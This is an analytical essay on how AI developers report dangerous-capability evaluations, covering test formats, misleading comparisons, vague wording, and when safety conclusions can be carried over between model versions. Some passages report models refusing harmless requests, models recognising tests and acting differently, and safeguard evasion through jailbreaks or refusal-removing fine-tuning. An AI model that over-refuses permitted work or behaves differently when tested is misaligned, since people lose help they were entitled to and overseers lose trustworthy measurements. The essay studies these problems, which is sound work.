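The table includes the best result from each report. Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those 16 were fully met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven for any test.

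A developer that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would have covered 16 criteria, while the best real test covered 11. Much of the improvement available in 2025 required no new science. For example, Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no human scores for a virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse for the same test.

The seven unmet criteria are harder to meet by copying. They include a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. Developers may have feared that publishing sample questions or elicitation methods would help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest showing the full elicitation method to an outside body that can publicly confirm it was sound. Anthropic had partly met the last of these criteria by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it had not explained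 how many thresholds a model would have to pass, or in what combination, before Anthropic changed its rating.

These scores probably make the industry look better than it was in spring 2025, because the researchers chose companies that already published a lot about dangerous-capability tests and left out others whose reports contained too little to grade.

### Three results that readers could easily misjudge

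Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better on every test, but not whether any of the models was good enough to be worrying. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The model's scores are the same in both charts, but a health ministry would pay attention only to the comparison with experts.

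As they point out, their chart compares scores from two different forms of the virology test. The experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini only had to pick one answer from a list. The experts would probably have scored higher on the easier form, so the chart makes Gemini look better against them than it should.

The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI used the single-answer format of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended format, which requires a model to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35 per cent. The easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models, so it did not show o3's improvement in a skill that matters for biological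 weapons.

OpenAI stated which form it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI made a smaller omission by not explaining that two equal scores on this form might hide a difference. In the same report, it explained very clearly how its changes to ProtocolQA affected that test's difficulty.

The third case is a private test of 33 questions in the Claude Opus 4 report. Anthropic described its subject as biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway" but printed no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a good answer was a general summary or precise instructions. A high score would be much more alarming if the questions required planning and precise instructions. With only 33 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval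 of about 17 points on either side, so a sample question with its dangerous details blacked out would have helped readers more than another decimal place in the score.

### One result rewritten for a policymaker

A member of a legislature's staff who reads "o3: 59%, o1: 59%" will reasonably conclude that nothing has changed. The same evidence, including SecureBio's later results, could be put like this:

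> Anyone trying to grow a virus has to work out why experiments fail. On a test of written questions about such failures, o3 found all the correct answers to 44 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent for the older model o1. An easier version, in which the model picks one answer from a list, had shown no difference between them, but it may be too easy to tell strong models apart. These results are evidence that o3 knows more about troubleshooting than o1. Only a trial with people could show whether a beginner could use its advice to rescue a real experiment.

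The paragraph begins with the danger, because readers can't interpret the score without knowing why the skill matters. It gives the more informative result first and explains why the other result looks different. It also states what evidence a stronger claim would need, so that nobody quotes the 44 per cent as the chance of a successful attack.

It would be better if it also gave the score of human virologists on the same form of the test and stated how uncertain the results are. If the test had 322 questions, like the virology test that OpenAI later gave Astra, the nine-point gap between the models would have a 95 per cent interval from about 1.5 to 16.5 points. We could then be fairly sure that there was an improvement, but not how large it was. Policymakers need a sentence explaining this, but not the formula.

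### Have cards improved since?

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and they called for others to repeat the exercise on newer models. As of November 2026, no one seems to have published STREAM scores for 2026 cards. The detailed biology results in OpenAI's Astra card and the version labels in Anthropic's June 2026 card are somewhat encouraging, but both companies were already among the most open in 2025.

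*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is part of a broader comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The July 2025 edition lists the tests each company reported for each danger, with brief remarks such as "high level of detail". One entry covers five tests of whether a model can evade oversight and seven of how well it reasons about itself and its situation. Readers can use the list to check whether a company tested for a danger at all. They can't convert it into a STREAM score, and a long list of tests can look impressive even if no reader could interpret the results.

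The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, covers a company's openness more generally. Its December 2025 edition includes the *Google Transparency Report*, which gives a score and an explanation for each indicator. Google earned a point for disclosing its web crawlers and how website owners can keep them out. Under public training datasets, the graders entered "not disclosed" and noted that Google had explained why it withheld them. A transparency index can reasonably cover these topics, but a company could earn many such points without helping anyone understand a biology evaluation score.

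### Choosing the comparison

A developer can mislead readers with accurate numbers if it changes the comparison from one test to the next. The invented figures below show how often three models from the same company fail two tests, so lower is better.

| Test | Older large model | Recent small model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Obeying hidden instructions | 5% | 11% | 8% |

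The company can truthfully report an improvement on both tests if it compares the new model with the older large one on flattery and with the recent small one on hidden instructions. But the full table shows that the new model came second on both.

Google published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, and a separate 217-page report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The blogger thezvi accused Google of comparing Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always came out ahead. According to thezvi, the clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

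In thezvi's account of the executive summary, Google does change the comparison model. It compares Argon with 3.1 Pro on handling forbidden content, but with 3.8 Flash on resisting prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads). That alone doesn't show that Google picked whichever comparison was more flattering. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a page listing all its cards, dates the 3.1 Pro entry to February 2026, with no later Pro model, and the 3.8 Flash entry to September. Google could have had an ordinary reason to use either one, as its latest Pro model or as its latest Gemini language model of any size. The charge is plausible but unproven, and Google could answer it by publishing all three models' scores on every test in a single table.

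Developers can make a model's results look better by choosing what to compare them with. A developer that wants its new model to look like an improvement on tests of good behaviour can compare it with a weak predecessor. On tests of help with weapons, a developer seeking to justify a release may prefer a highly capable rival, to show that its model is no worse than others already on the market. To prevent both, a developer could fix its comparison models before it sees any results and use the same ones throughout. If a test is too new for an older model to have a score, the developer should either run the test on that model or state why it did not.

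### Phrases that need a number

Wording can mislead readers as much as a badly chosen comparison. "Above human average" could refer to the public, biology students or virologists, and a model can beat the average virologist while falling well short of the best ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says in its introduction that the model has "state-of-the-art performance" on challenging benchmarks. Such a claim means little unless readers know which rival models xAI included in the comparison and when it was made.

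Argon's documents contain several phrases of this kind, some of them in passages that thezvi quotes.

| Phrase | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|
| Red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds" | The thresholds and the results |
| Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios" | The success rate, and the number of attempts an attacker had |
| "No significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" | The measured speed-up, and the amount Google would call significant |

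The word "most" is especially uninformative when attackers can try again. It describes both a model that resists 90 per cent of attacks and one that resists 99.9 per cent, but in 20 independent attempts an attacker has an 88 per cent chance of getting past the first and only a 2 per cent chance of getting past the second.

The central finding of the Argon report is even harder to interpret. Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". The thresholds concern cyberattacks, biological information, and a model's ability to evade human oversight. "Unmitigated" means the finding applies to Argon without its safeguards. "Approaching" means the model might be near a threshold, but not necessarily past it. "Cannot rule out" is a precautionary claim, like OpenAI's about Astra's biological capabilities.

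Readers can easily lose one of these qualifications. Even thezvi, who reads such documents regularly, paraphrased the finding as capabilities "potentially crossing key thresholds", which is stronger than "approaching" them. A clearer version would separate the claims: "Without safeguards, Argon may be close to the level at which it could significantly help people carry out major cyberattacks. Our tests do not show that it has reached this level, but they are not strong enough to show that it is safely below it, so we have added safeguards." This version is longer, but a journalist could shorten it without changing its meaning.

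Some numbers need as much explanation as the vague phrases. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43 per cent of its automated behavioural audits scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness (recognising a test), compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge then gave a score from 1 to 10.

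The 43 per cent figure counts audits that scored 6 or more, which requires evidence that recognising the test affected a concrete choice. Most readers would probably take it as the share of tests the model recognised. That share may be higher, because transcripts in which the model noticed the test but did nothing about it score lower. The figure also doesn't show how the choices changed, so it doesn't mean that the model behaved better than usual in 43 per cent of the audits. The main complaint in cheema's LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers don't know how much to discount the other alignment results. An estimate printed beside the 43 per cent would let them judge this.

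### What "safer than its predecessor" means

Companies often say at launch that a model is "safer than its predecessor". Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when Anthropic says this, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The claim is therefore only as good as the tests, so readers need to know which tests were used.

Anthropic also distinguishes these tests, which it calls safety evaluations, from tests of capability. Safety evaluations measure whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. A new model can do better on them and still be more dangerous if misused. For example, Astra refused far more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, but OpenAI also rated its cyber capabilities Critical. Astra is safer than Sol in that it refuses more often, but more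 dangerous if someone gets past the refusals. A card that simply calls it "safer" omits that danger, which a security official needs to know about.

Even refusal rates are an uncertain guide to safety. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a person in crisis who needed support. Anthropic recommends that developers measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Suppose that one model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and 30 per cent of harmless ones, while another refuses 97 per cent of harmful requests and 2 per cent of harmless ones. The first is slightly better at preventing misuse but much worse for a biology student with an honest question. A reader who saw only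 the rates for harmful requests would not know that the first model rejects far more harmless ones.

The number of messages in a test also affects the result. Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message of a conversation well and respond badly by the fifth, because people often lead up to a harmful request gradually. A refusal rate from single questions may therefore overstate how often the model refuses in real conversations. Instead of "refused 97 per cent of harmful requests", developers should write "refused 97 per cent of harmful requests made in a single message", then give the result for longer conversations or say that they didn't test them.

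Ryan also makes recommendations that match much of STREAM, including checking automated graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and recording the test configuration. Anthropic's advice is somewhat credible because the company admits that its own launch claims depend on tests of uneven quality. It would be more credible if the company's next card named the test and gave both scores and the uncertainty for each comparison.

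### A layer to help readers interpret scores

Readers who want to compare results across companies have to collect them from cards, leaderboards, papers and blog posts in incompatible formats. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that gathers published results into one database and adds warnings about how far readers can rely on them. The project is separate from EvalCards, the brief form described earlier, although Ruchira Dhar worked on both.

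Each score has a place in a five-level hierarchy, from a family of related benchmarks down to a particular scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. In the database, the score belongs to the MATH family, comes from a collection published by the company Artificial Analysis, and measures accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500. Readers can then see that the score doesn't cover every kind of question in the family. The same system could have listed o3's scores of 59 and 44 per cent under different scoring rules, so that readers wouldn't mistake them for two attempts at the same test.

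The tool then adds four kinds of warning or label:

- **Reproducibility:** settings someone would need to repeat the test, such as the prompt and the limit on answer length, are missing.
- **Completeness:** the proportion of recommended information that is available for a benchmark.
- **Provenance:** whether the score comes from the developer or an outsider, with known risks of the benchmark.
- **Comparability:** differences in set-up, or different scores from different organizations.

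Users can choose between a Research mode and a Policy mode. This is sensible because an engineer repeating a test needs the temperature setting, while a policymaker may need to know only that no outsider has repeated the test. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers to decide what information to include, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and people in policy about what they needed.

They applied the tool to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of model, benchmark and scoring-rule combinations. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, the results came from a single party. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. A single score in a card therefore deserves caution even if the developer is honest,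 because another careful tester might well get a different one.

These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, not only tests for dangerous capabilities. Some of the missing information may exist in a document that nobody has entered in the database. The tool is least helpful for a private biology test, which may have only one published score and nothing to compare it with. A Policy mode can warn that a score comes from the developer alone, but the developer still has to explain what the score implies about an attack.

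### Fourteen pages or 217?

In 2025, critics usually complained that model cards were too short. Fortune reported that an expert on AI governance had called Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager", and that Meta's card for Llama 4, which was similar in length and detail, had drawn similar criticism. Google promised one fuller safety report for each family of models. By November 2025, Google DeepMind was publishing a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous capabilities, and the Argon report is now more than 15 times as long as Argon's card.

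thezvi welcomed the division into a short card and a long report, but found the report frustrating. It often dwelt on the wrong details, and many scores came without enough explanation to show what they meant. The contents list gives some support to the first complaint. Google DeepMind devotes about eleven pages to assessing Argon against its threshold for harmful manipulation and about two to the equivalent assessment for cyberattacks. Yet cyberattacks, not manipulation, are among the dangers for which Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching a threshold. Two pages may be enough if they contain the decisive results, but readers should expect the most space where the conclusion is most doubtful.

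At two minutes a page, the whole report takes more than seven hours to read. Few legislators or journalists will read that much about one model, let alone about every new one. Most people will learn about Argon from the card, the executive summary or someone else's account. If the developer discloses an important qualification only on page 80, most of the public won't learn of it.

Long reports help even people who never read them, because specialists can check the details and tell others what they find, as thezvi did with the changing comparisons. A reader with only a 14-page card would have been much less likely to notice the pattern. Full detail also discourages exaggeration in the summary, because someone may compare the two. But a long report isn't necessarily an open one. The evidence that matters most to a decision may remain inside the company however much it publishes, according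 to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a reading of eight documents from four developers.

Dividing the information between documents also creates problems. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about known limitations and acceptable uses. This avoids repetition, but readers have to work out whether everything in the older card still applies. Corrections can also end up in the wrong place. Anthropic found incorrect numbers in its Claude Opus 4 card and published the right ones on 5 August 2025 in an addendum about a different model, Claude Opus 4.1. Until Anthropic later corrected the original card and recorded the change there, anyone who read only that card had the wrong figures.

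The best arrangement is a short summary backed by a full report. The summary may leave out only details that would change few readers' view of the risk, such as the number of graders or the temperature setting. It must say when a reassuring score comes from an easier form of the test, when a conclusion applies only with safeguards on, and when staff disagreed about the rating. It could spend one page on each danger, giving the conclusion, the result that best supports it, the strongest evidence against it and the effect of the safeguards, and citing a page of the full report for every claim.

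Before publication, a developer can easily test such a summary by giving it to ten people outside the company and asking them whether the model has reached the threshold, how sure the developer is, and what would happen if the safeguards failed. If half of them think "cannot rule out" means "has reached", the developer should rewrite the summary.

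## When can a safety conclusion be carried over from one model version to the next?

Suppose a developer spends two months assessing a model and publishes a report. Six weeks later it has a new version that is slightly better at programming and can search the web. Repeating the whole assessment would probably be wasteful, but it would be reckless to assume that nothing has changed. The developer can instead carry over its earlier conclusion, applying it to the new version after checking that the differences don't undermine it.

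What the developer has to check depends on the conclusion.

| Earlier conclusion | It fails if | What the card must show |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is absent | The new version, or the way people use it, is more capable | Comparable scores for both versions, with any increase inside a stated margin |
| The safeguards suffice | The model, its tools or its attackers have changed | Fresh attacks on the new version with its current safeguards |
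| The model behaves as intended | Further training has changed its behaviour | Behavioural tests on the final version |

### When the earlier model lacked the capability

A rule-out result still holds for a later version that is no more capable. Many releases, such as smaller models that are cheaper to run, probably meet this condition. But the card must show that a release meets it by reporting scores from both versions, because a developer can't reliably predict from its training plan which skills will improve.

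The comparison can't rely on a saturated test. A developer that carried over a conclusion from o1 to o3 because the two models tied on the easier form of the virology test would have missed the improvement that the harder form showed.

Both versions also need equally strong elicitation, and the new one should have every tool that its users will have. Web search, a larger computing budget or a lower price can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. If a model succeeds at an attack 5 per cent of the time and an attacker can afford ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 40 per cent. At a tenth of the price, the attacker can afford 100 attempts and the chance rises above 99 per cent, although the model's average score is the same.

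Sometimes the original conclusion becomes doubtful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer in this position could still carry over the claim that the risk was low, but would have to reconsider the claim that the model was below the threshold. A card should therefore state exactly which claim it carries over.

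A conclusion that a model may be dangerous is much easier to carry over than a conclusion that it is safe. If a developer found that a model had a dangerous capability, or couldn't rule it out, it can treat the next version the same way. If that turns out to be a mistake, the main result is unnecessary safeguards. The developer still has to check whether the new version has reached a higher threshold.

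### When the earlier safeguards were good enough

A test of safeguards shows how particular attackers fared against a particular model with its tools and classifiers. A new model may understand requests written in a code that the classifiers can't read, and a new file-upload tool gives attackers another place to hide instructions. If the model has also become more capable, each answer that gets past the safeguards is more useful to an attacker, so blocking the same share of requests as before may no longer be enough.

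Anthropic's July 2026 policy reflects this last point in its recommendations for the industry. For known types of biological and chemical weapons, a developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The standard is higher for novel weapons, where even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. If a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, its developer can't rely on evidence that the safeguards met the standard for known ones.

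Attackers improve even when the model doesn't change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an idea of how quickly. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and had hundreds of participants. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run between April and September, and recorded the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Well-funded attackers may build similar systems, and safeguards that held against human testers in April could then fail against automated attacks in October.

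A card that relies on an earlier assessment of safeguards should therefore report new tests of attacks on the new version, including every jailbreak known to have worked on related models. It should give the date of these tests, the effort the testers made, and any changes to tools and classifiers. The earlier assessment still helps testers decide where to start.

### When the earlier model behaved well

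The conclusion that a model behaves well is the hardest to carry over, because training can change a model's behaviour without changing its capability scores. In Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, Llama models lost most of their refusals while their chemistry scores barely changed. Anyone who repeated only the capability test would have missed the loss of refusals. That fine-tuning was meant to remove refusals, but ordinary training can also have unintended side effects.

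Anthropic still relies partly on evidence from earlier models. In its August 2026 risk report, it argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and has gone unnoticed. One of the four claims supporting this argument is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely. The others concern experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes of the models in question, and a direct assessment of their alignment. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

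This use of carry-over is sensible because the argument doesn't depend on it alone. A good record is weak evidence by itself. Suppose ten earlier models showed no severe misalignment, and each new model has the same independent chance of developing it. At 95 per cent confidence, that chance could still be as high as 26 per cent, and this limit holds only if testers would have noticed the problem in the earlier models.

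A card should describe all training since the earlier assessment and report behavioural tests on the final version. If the developer repeated only some of the tests, it should explain why the training was unlikely to affect the results of the others.

### The European Union's rules on "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has detailed rules for carry-over. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that developers can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Chapter covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must always consider four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Carry-over applies to one risk at a time, so a developer might carry over a conclusion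 about biology to a new version but still need a full assessment for cyberattacks.

The earlier model must be a safe reference model for the risk in question. It has to meet three conditions:

- **Assessment:** It was on the market before the Chapter's publication, or the developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable, and sent its report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models.
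- **Knowledge:** The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and access to tools. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
- **No contrary evidence:** There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

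Models already on the market in July 2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can meet the first condition without a full assessment under the Code. This exception matters less over time, because new frontier models usually outscore these older models.

A later model counts as similarly safe or safer for that risk if it meets three further conditions:

- **Scenarios:** After working through the risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
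- **Scores:** On light but state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- **Other differences:** No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

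Developers must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in their knowledge of the reference model. In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a developer can't combine the low capability scores of one version with the strong safeguards of another.

The condition on other differences is the weakest, because it mostly concerns *known* differences, and a developer that runs few behavioural tests will know of few. The comparison can also miss progress by attackers. If a new kind of jailbreak works equally well on both models, the later model is still as safe as the reference model, even though both are less safe than before. The developer would have to notice this and withdraw the reference model's status.

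A model that qualifies exempts its developer from several duties.

| Normal duty | Exemption |
|---|---|
| Have qualified independent evaluators test the model | Applies to each risk for which the model qualifies |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Applies to each risk for which the model qualifies |
| Update the AI Office's report on a top model at least every six months | Applies if the model qualifies for every risk the developer identified |
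| Publish a summary of that report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Applies if the model qualifies |
| Publish a summary of the safety framework where this is necessary for the same purpose | Applies if all the developer's models qualify |

The developer must still send the AI Office a report that justifies the status of both models, so the regulator sees the argument for carry-over. But independent evaluators may never test that argument, and the public may never read it. This limited scrutiny is reasonable for a small model well behind the frontier. It is much harder to defend for a flagship model that barely qualifies, because a mistake would matter more and fewer people could find it.

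If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped for the later model. Six months is a long time in the current market. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). At that rate, models progress about as much in six months as they used to in 11.

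The concept of "similarly safe or safer models" already appears outside the Code. METR (2025) included a section on it in an example safety framework that any company may copy.

### How small steps add up

The Code doesn't explicitly state whether a model that used these exemptions can become the reference model for the next one. A new reference model needs a full assessment, and the rule on lost status mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. This suggests that a model whose developer skipped those parts doesn't qualify. The AI Office should clarify this, because small changes between versions can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows.

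Suppose a developer decides that it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability once a model scores 60 per cent on a laboratory test. It fully assesses a model that scores 40 per cent, then skips a new assessment for any later version that scores no more than 5 points above its predecessor. If each version gains 4 points, the fifth new version will reach 60 per cent without a new assessment.

| Version | Score | Gain over predecessor | Gain over reference model |
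|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | | |
| First successor | 44% | 4 | 4 |
| Second successor | 48% | 4 | 8 |
| Third successor | 52% | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth successor | 56% | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth successor | 60% | 4 | 20 |

No release broke the rule, yet the fifth successor has reached the threshold without a full assessment. If the developer had compared every version with the reference model, the second successor would have needed a full assessment, because it was 8 points ahead.

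After that assessment, the second successor could become the new reference model. This change is acceptable because a full assessment examines how dangerous the model is, not only how much it differs from the last one. But a fixed margin is not enough when the reference model scores close to the line. If the developer had fully assessed the fourth successor, at 56 per cent, a 5-point margin would have let the next version score 61 per cent. A sound rule therefore needs a second limit that keeps every version safely below the line, whatever the reference model scored.

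Safeguards can drift in the same way. If a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests falls by one percentage point with each release, from 99 to 94 per cent over five releases, each drop looks trivial. But by the end, six times as many dangerous requests get through.

### Why "no significant increase" is not enough

So far the example has treated scores as exact. Now suppose the test has 48 questions and each version scores about 50 per cent. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

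√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of questions for each version. Here it is about 10 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval extends roughly 20 points to either side of the measured difference.

If the old version answers 24 questions correctly and the new one answers 31, the gain is about 15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −5 to 34. Because the interval includes zero, the developer can truthfully report "no significant increase", even though the best estimate is a large increase and the real one could be twice as large. A shorter test makes a significant result less likely, so the developer can make this claim more easily when the evidence is weaker.

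Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. Applying such a test to model versions would shift the burden of proof to the developer. The developer would choose in advance the largest increase in dangerous capability it would accept, and could carry over its safety conclusion only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase were below that margin. A short test would make this condition harder to meet because it produces a wider interval.

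With a margin of 5 points, a comparison of two independent runs of 48 questions would fail even if the scores were identical, because the upper end of the interval for the difference would be 20 points. The developer would need 768 questions per run to bring that down to 5, and about 1,570 for an 80 per cent chance of passing when the two versions are equally capable.

Comparing the versions question by question makes the task easier. If both versions answer the same questions, a hard question tends to lower both scores and an easy one tends to raise both, so much of the variation cancels out. The variance of the difference is then

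(d − g²)/n

where d is the share of questions that exactly one version answers correctly, and g is the gap between the two scores. Suppose both versions get 24 of the 48 questions right, but each correctly answers three that the other gets wrong. Then d is 6/48, or 12.5 per cent, and g is zero. The interval shrinks from about 20 points on either side to about 10, although this is a rough figure with only six disagreements. To get it down to 5 points, the developer would need 192 questions instead of 768.

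Comparing the two versions question by question narrows the interval most when they agree on most questions, as successive versions of one model often will. Readers can't calculate the narrower interval from two percentages, so a card should also report how many questions only the old version got right and how many only the new one did.

Even the narrower interval is too wide for a 5-point margin on a 48-question test. The developer could write more questions, or justify a wider margin if the reference model scores far from the line. If the line is at 60 per cent, a 10-point increase would be much less worrying from a reference score of 30 per cent than from 52 per cent.

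The Code's condition that *all* scores be no higher has the opposite problem. A new version that is exactly as capable as the reference model will score higher on any one test about half the time by chance. Across ten independent tests, it will score higher on at least one 99.9 per cent of the time, so developers will need the exceptions for measurement error and minor increases almost every time. A card should therefore state how large an increase the developer allowed on each test, and whether it chose that figure before seeing the scores.

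### What makes a company reassess

Developers' frameworks include rules for when a change is large enough to need a new assessment. Under its first rule, from September 2023, Anthropic planned a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of improvements from further training. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, so a threefold increase in each is a ninefold increase overall. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold until the next test.

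This system was hard to follow. Anthropic found that the three-month interval made its teams test often but less thoroughly. In an October 2024 review, it acknowledged that it had completed one round three days late and that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, because it could not use its methods to predict confidently how far a result would hold as models grew. This is a good reason to measure each new version directly rather than assume that an old result still leaves a safety margin.

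The February 2026 rewrite of the policy replaced these triggers. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. For internal models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed before.

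The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also rely on judgements about how large a change is.

| Framework | What calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A public model significantly more capable than those already analysed, an internal model with significantly greater risks, or the next periodic risk report |
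| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address, including major changes such as letting users fine-tune the model or releasing its weights |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The first external release of a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

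OpenAI's wording deals best with changes outside the model, such as letting users fine-tune it, which can defeat safeguards without any new training by the developer. Anthropic's trigger for public models depends only on capability, so an equally capable version with worse behaviour would not set it off. Anthropic does promise to report noteworthy changes in its safeguards, usually in the next risk report. That periodic report is the main strength of its system because it limits how long a mistaken judgement can last.

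All three rules are partly circular, because a developer has to know whether a version is significantly more capable before it can decide whether to test how capable it is. Developers can avoid this by running a short, fixed set of tests on every version, much like the light benchmarks in the EU Code, and publishing the score increase that would lead to a full assessment.

Anthropic's trigger could also allow the kind of drift in the 60 per cent example. It depends on how a new model compares with all those whose risks the company has analysed in public, including in system cards. If a brief carry-over argument in a card counts as an analysis, each release can become the point of comparison for the next. Anthropic could prevent this by counting only full assessments.

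In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. Some flexibility is justified, since a small change in training may be harmful even if a fourfold increase in compute is not. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer followed its rule if only the developer decides what "significantly" means.

### The case for carry-over, and the case against

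The strongest reason to carry a conclusion over is that thorough testing takes time. The European Commission's Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and evaluation methods. A developer that updated its model every month would barely finish one assessment before the next was due. Users would also wait longer for improvements, including repairs to safeguards. If every repair needed a full assessment, a known jailbreak could keep working for a month while testers confirmed that the model still couldn't design a toxin.

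Carry-over can also improve testing, because specialists in biological weapons are scarce and are more useful testing a model with new abilities than the fifth minor update of an old one. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval supports this argument, though the company was describing its own difficulties and had an interest in a looser schedule.

Carrying a safety conclusion over to a new model version repeats any mistake in the original assessment. If testers missed an ability in the reference model, every later card that relies on their work will omit it too. Readers may then take several cards as independent confirmations when they all depend on one faulty test. Comparing versions is also more likely to reveal an increase in a known ability than a new ability, because developers choose the tests with known threats in mind.

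The developer also decides for itself whether a conclusion carries over, and it saves time and money by finding that little has changed. Outsiders often have no right to check. Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a risk report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" a very high bar. A review that the Trust requests may be private and cover only part of the report. Under the EU Code, a developer that claims its new model is no more dangerous than the old one doesn't have to use external evaluators.

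These objections justify limiting carry-over, but not banning it. A developer can safely reuse a rule-out result for a version that is clearly weaker than the reference model and has no new tools. If a version is near a threshold, the developer should repeat the full assessment even if the measured increase is small. It should also repeat the assessment at regular intervals, even when nothing seems to have changed, because comparisons with the reference model can't reveal a mistake in the original assessment. A version should be exempt from outside testing only if an outsider has checked at least some of the developer's comparisons.

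### What the card should state

A card that relies on an earlier model's assessment needs to give readers enough information to dispute the comparison between the two models. The table shows an example for an invented Model B, whose developer relies on its assessment of Model A.

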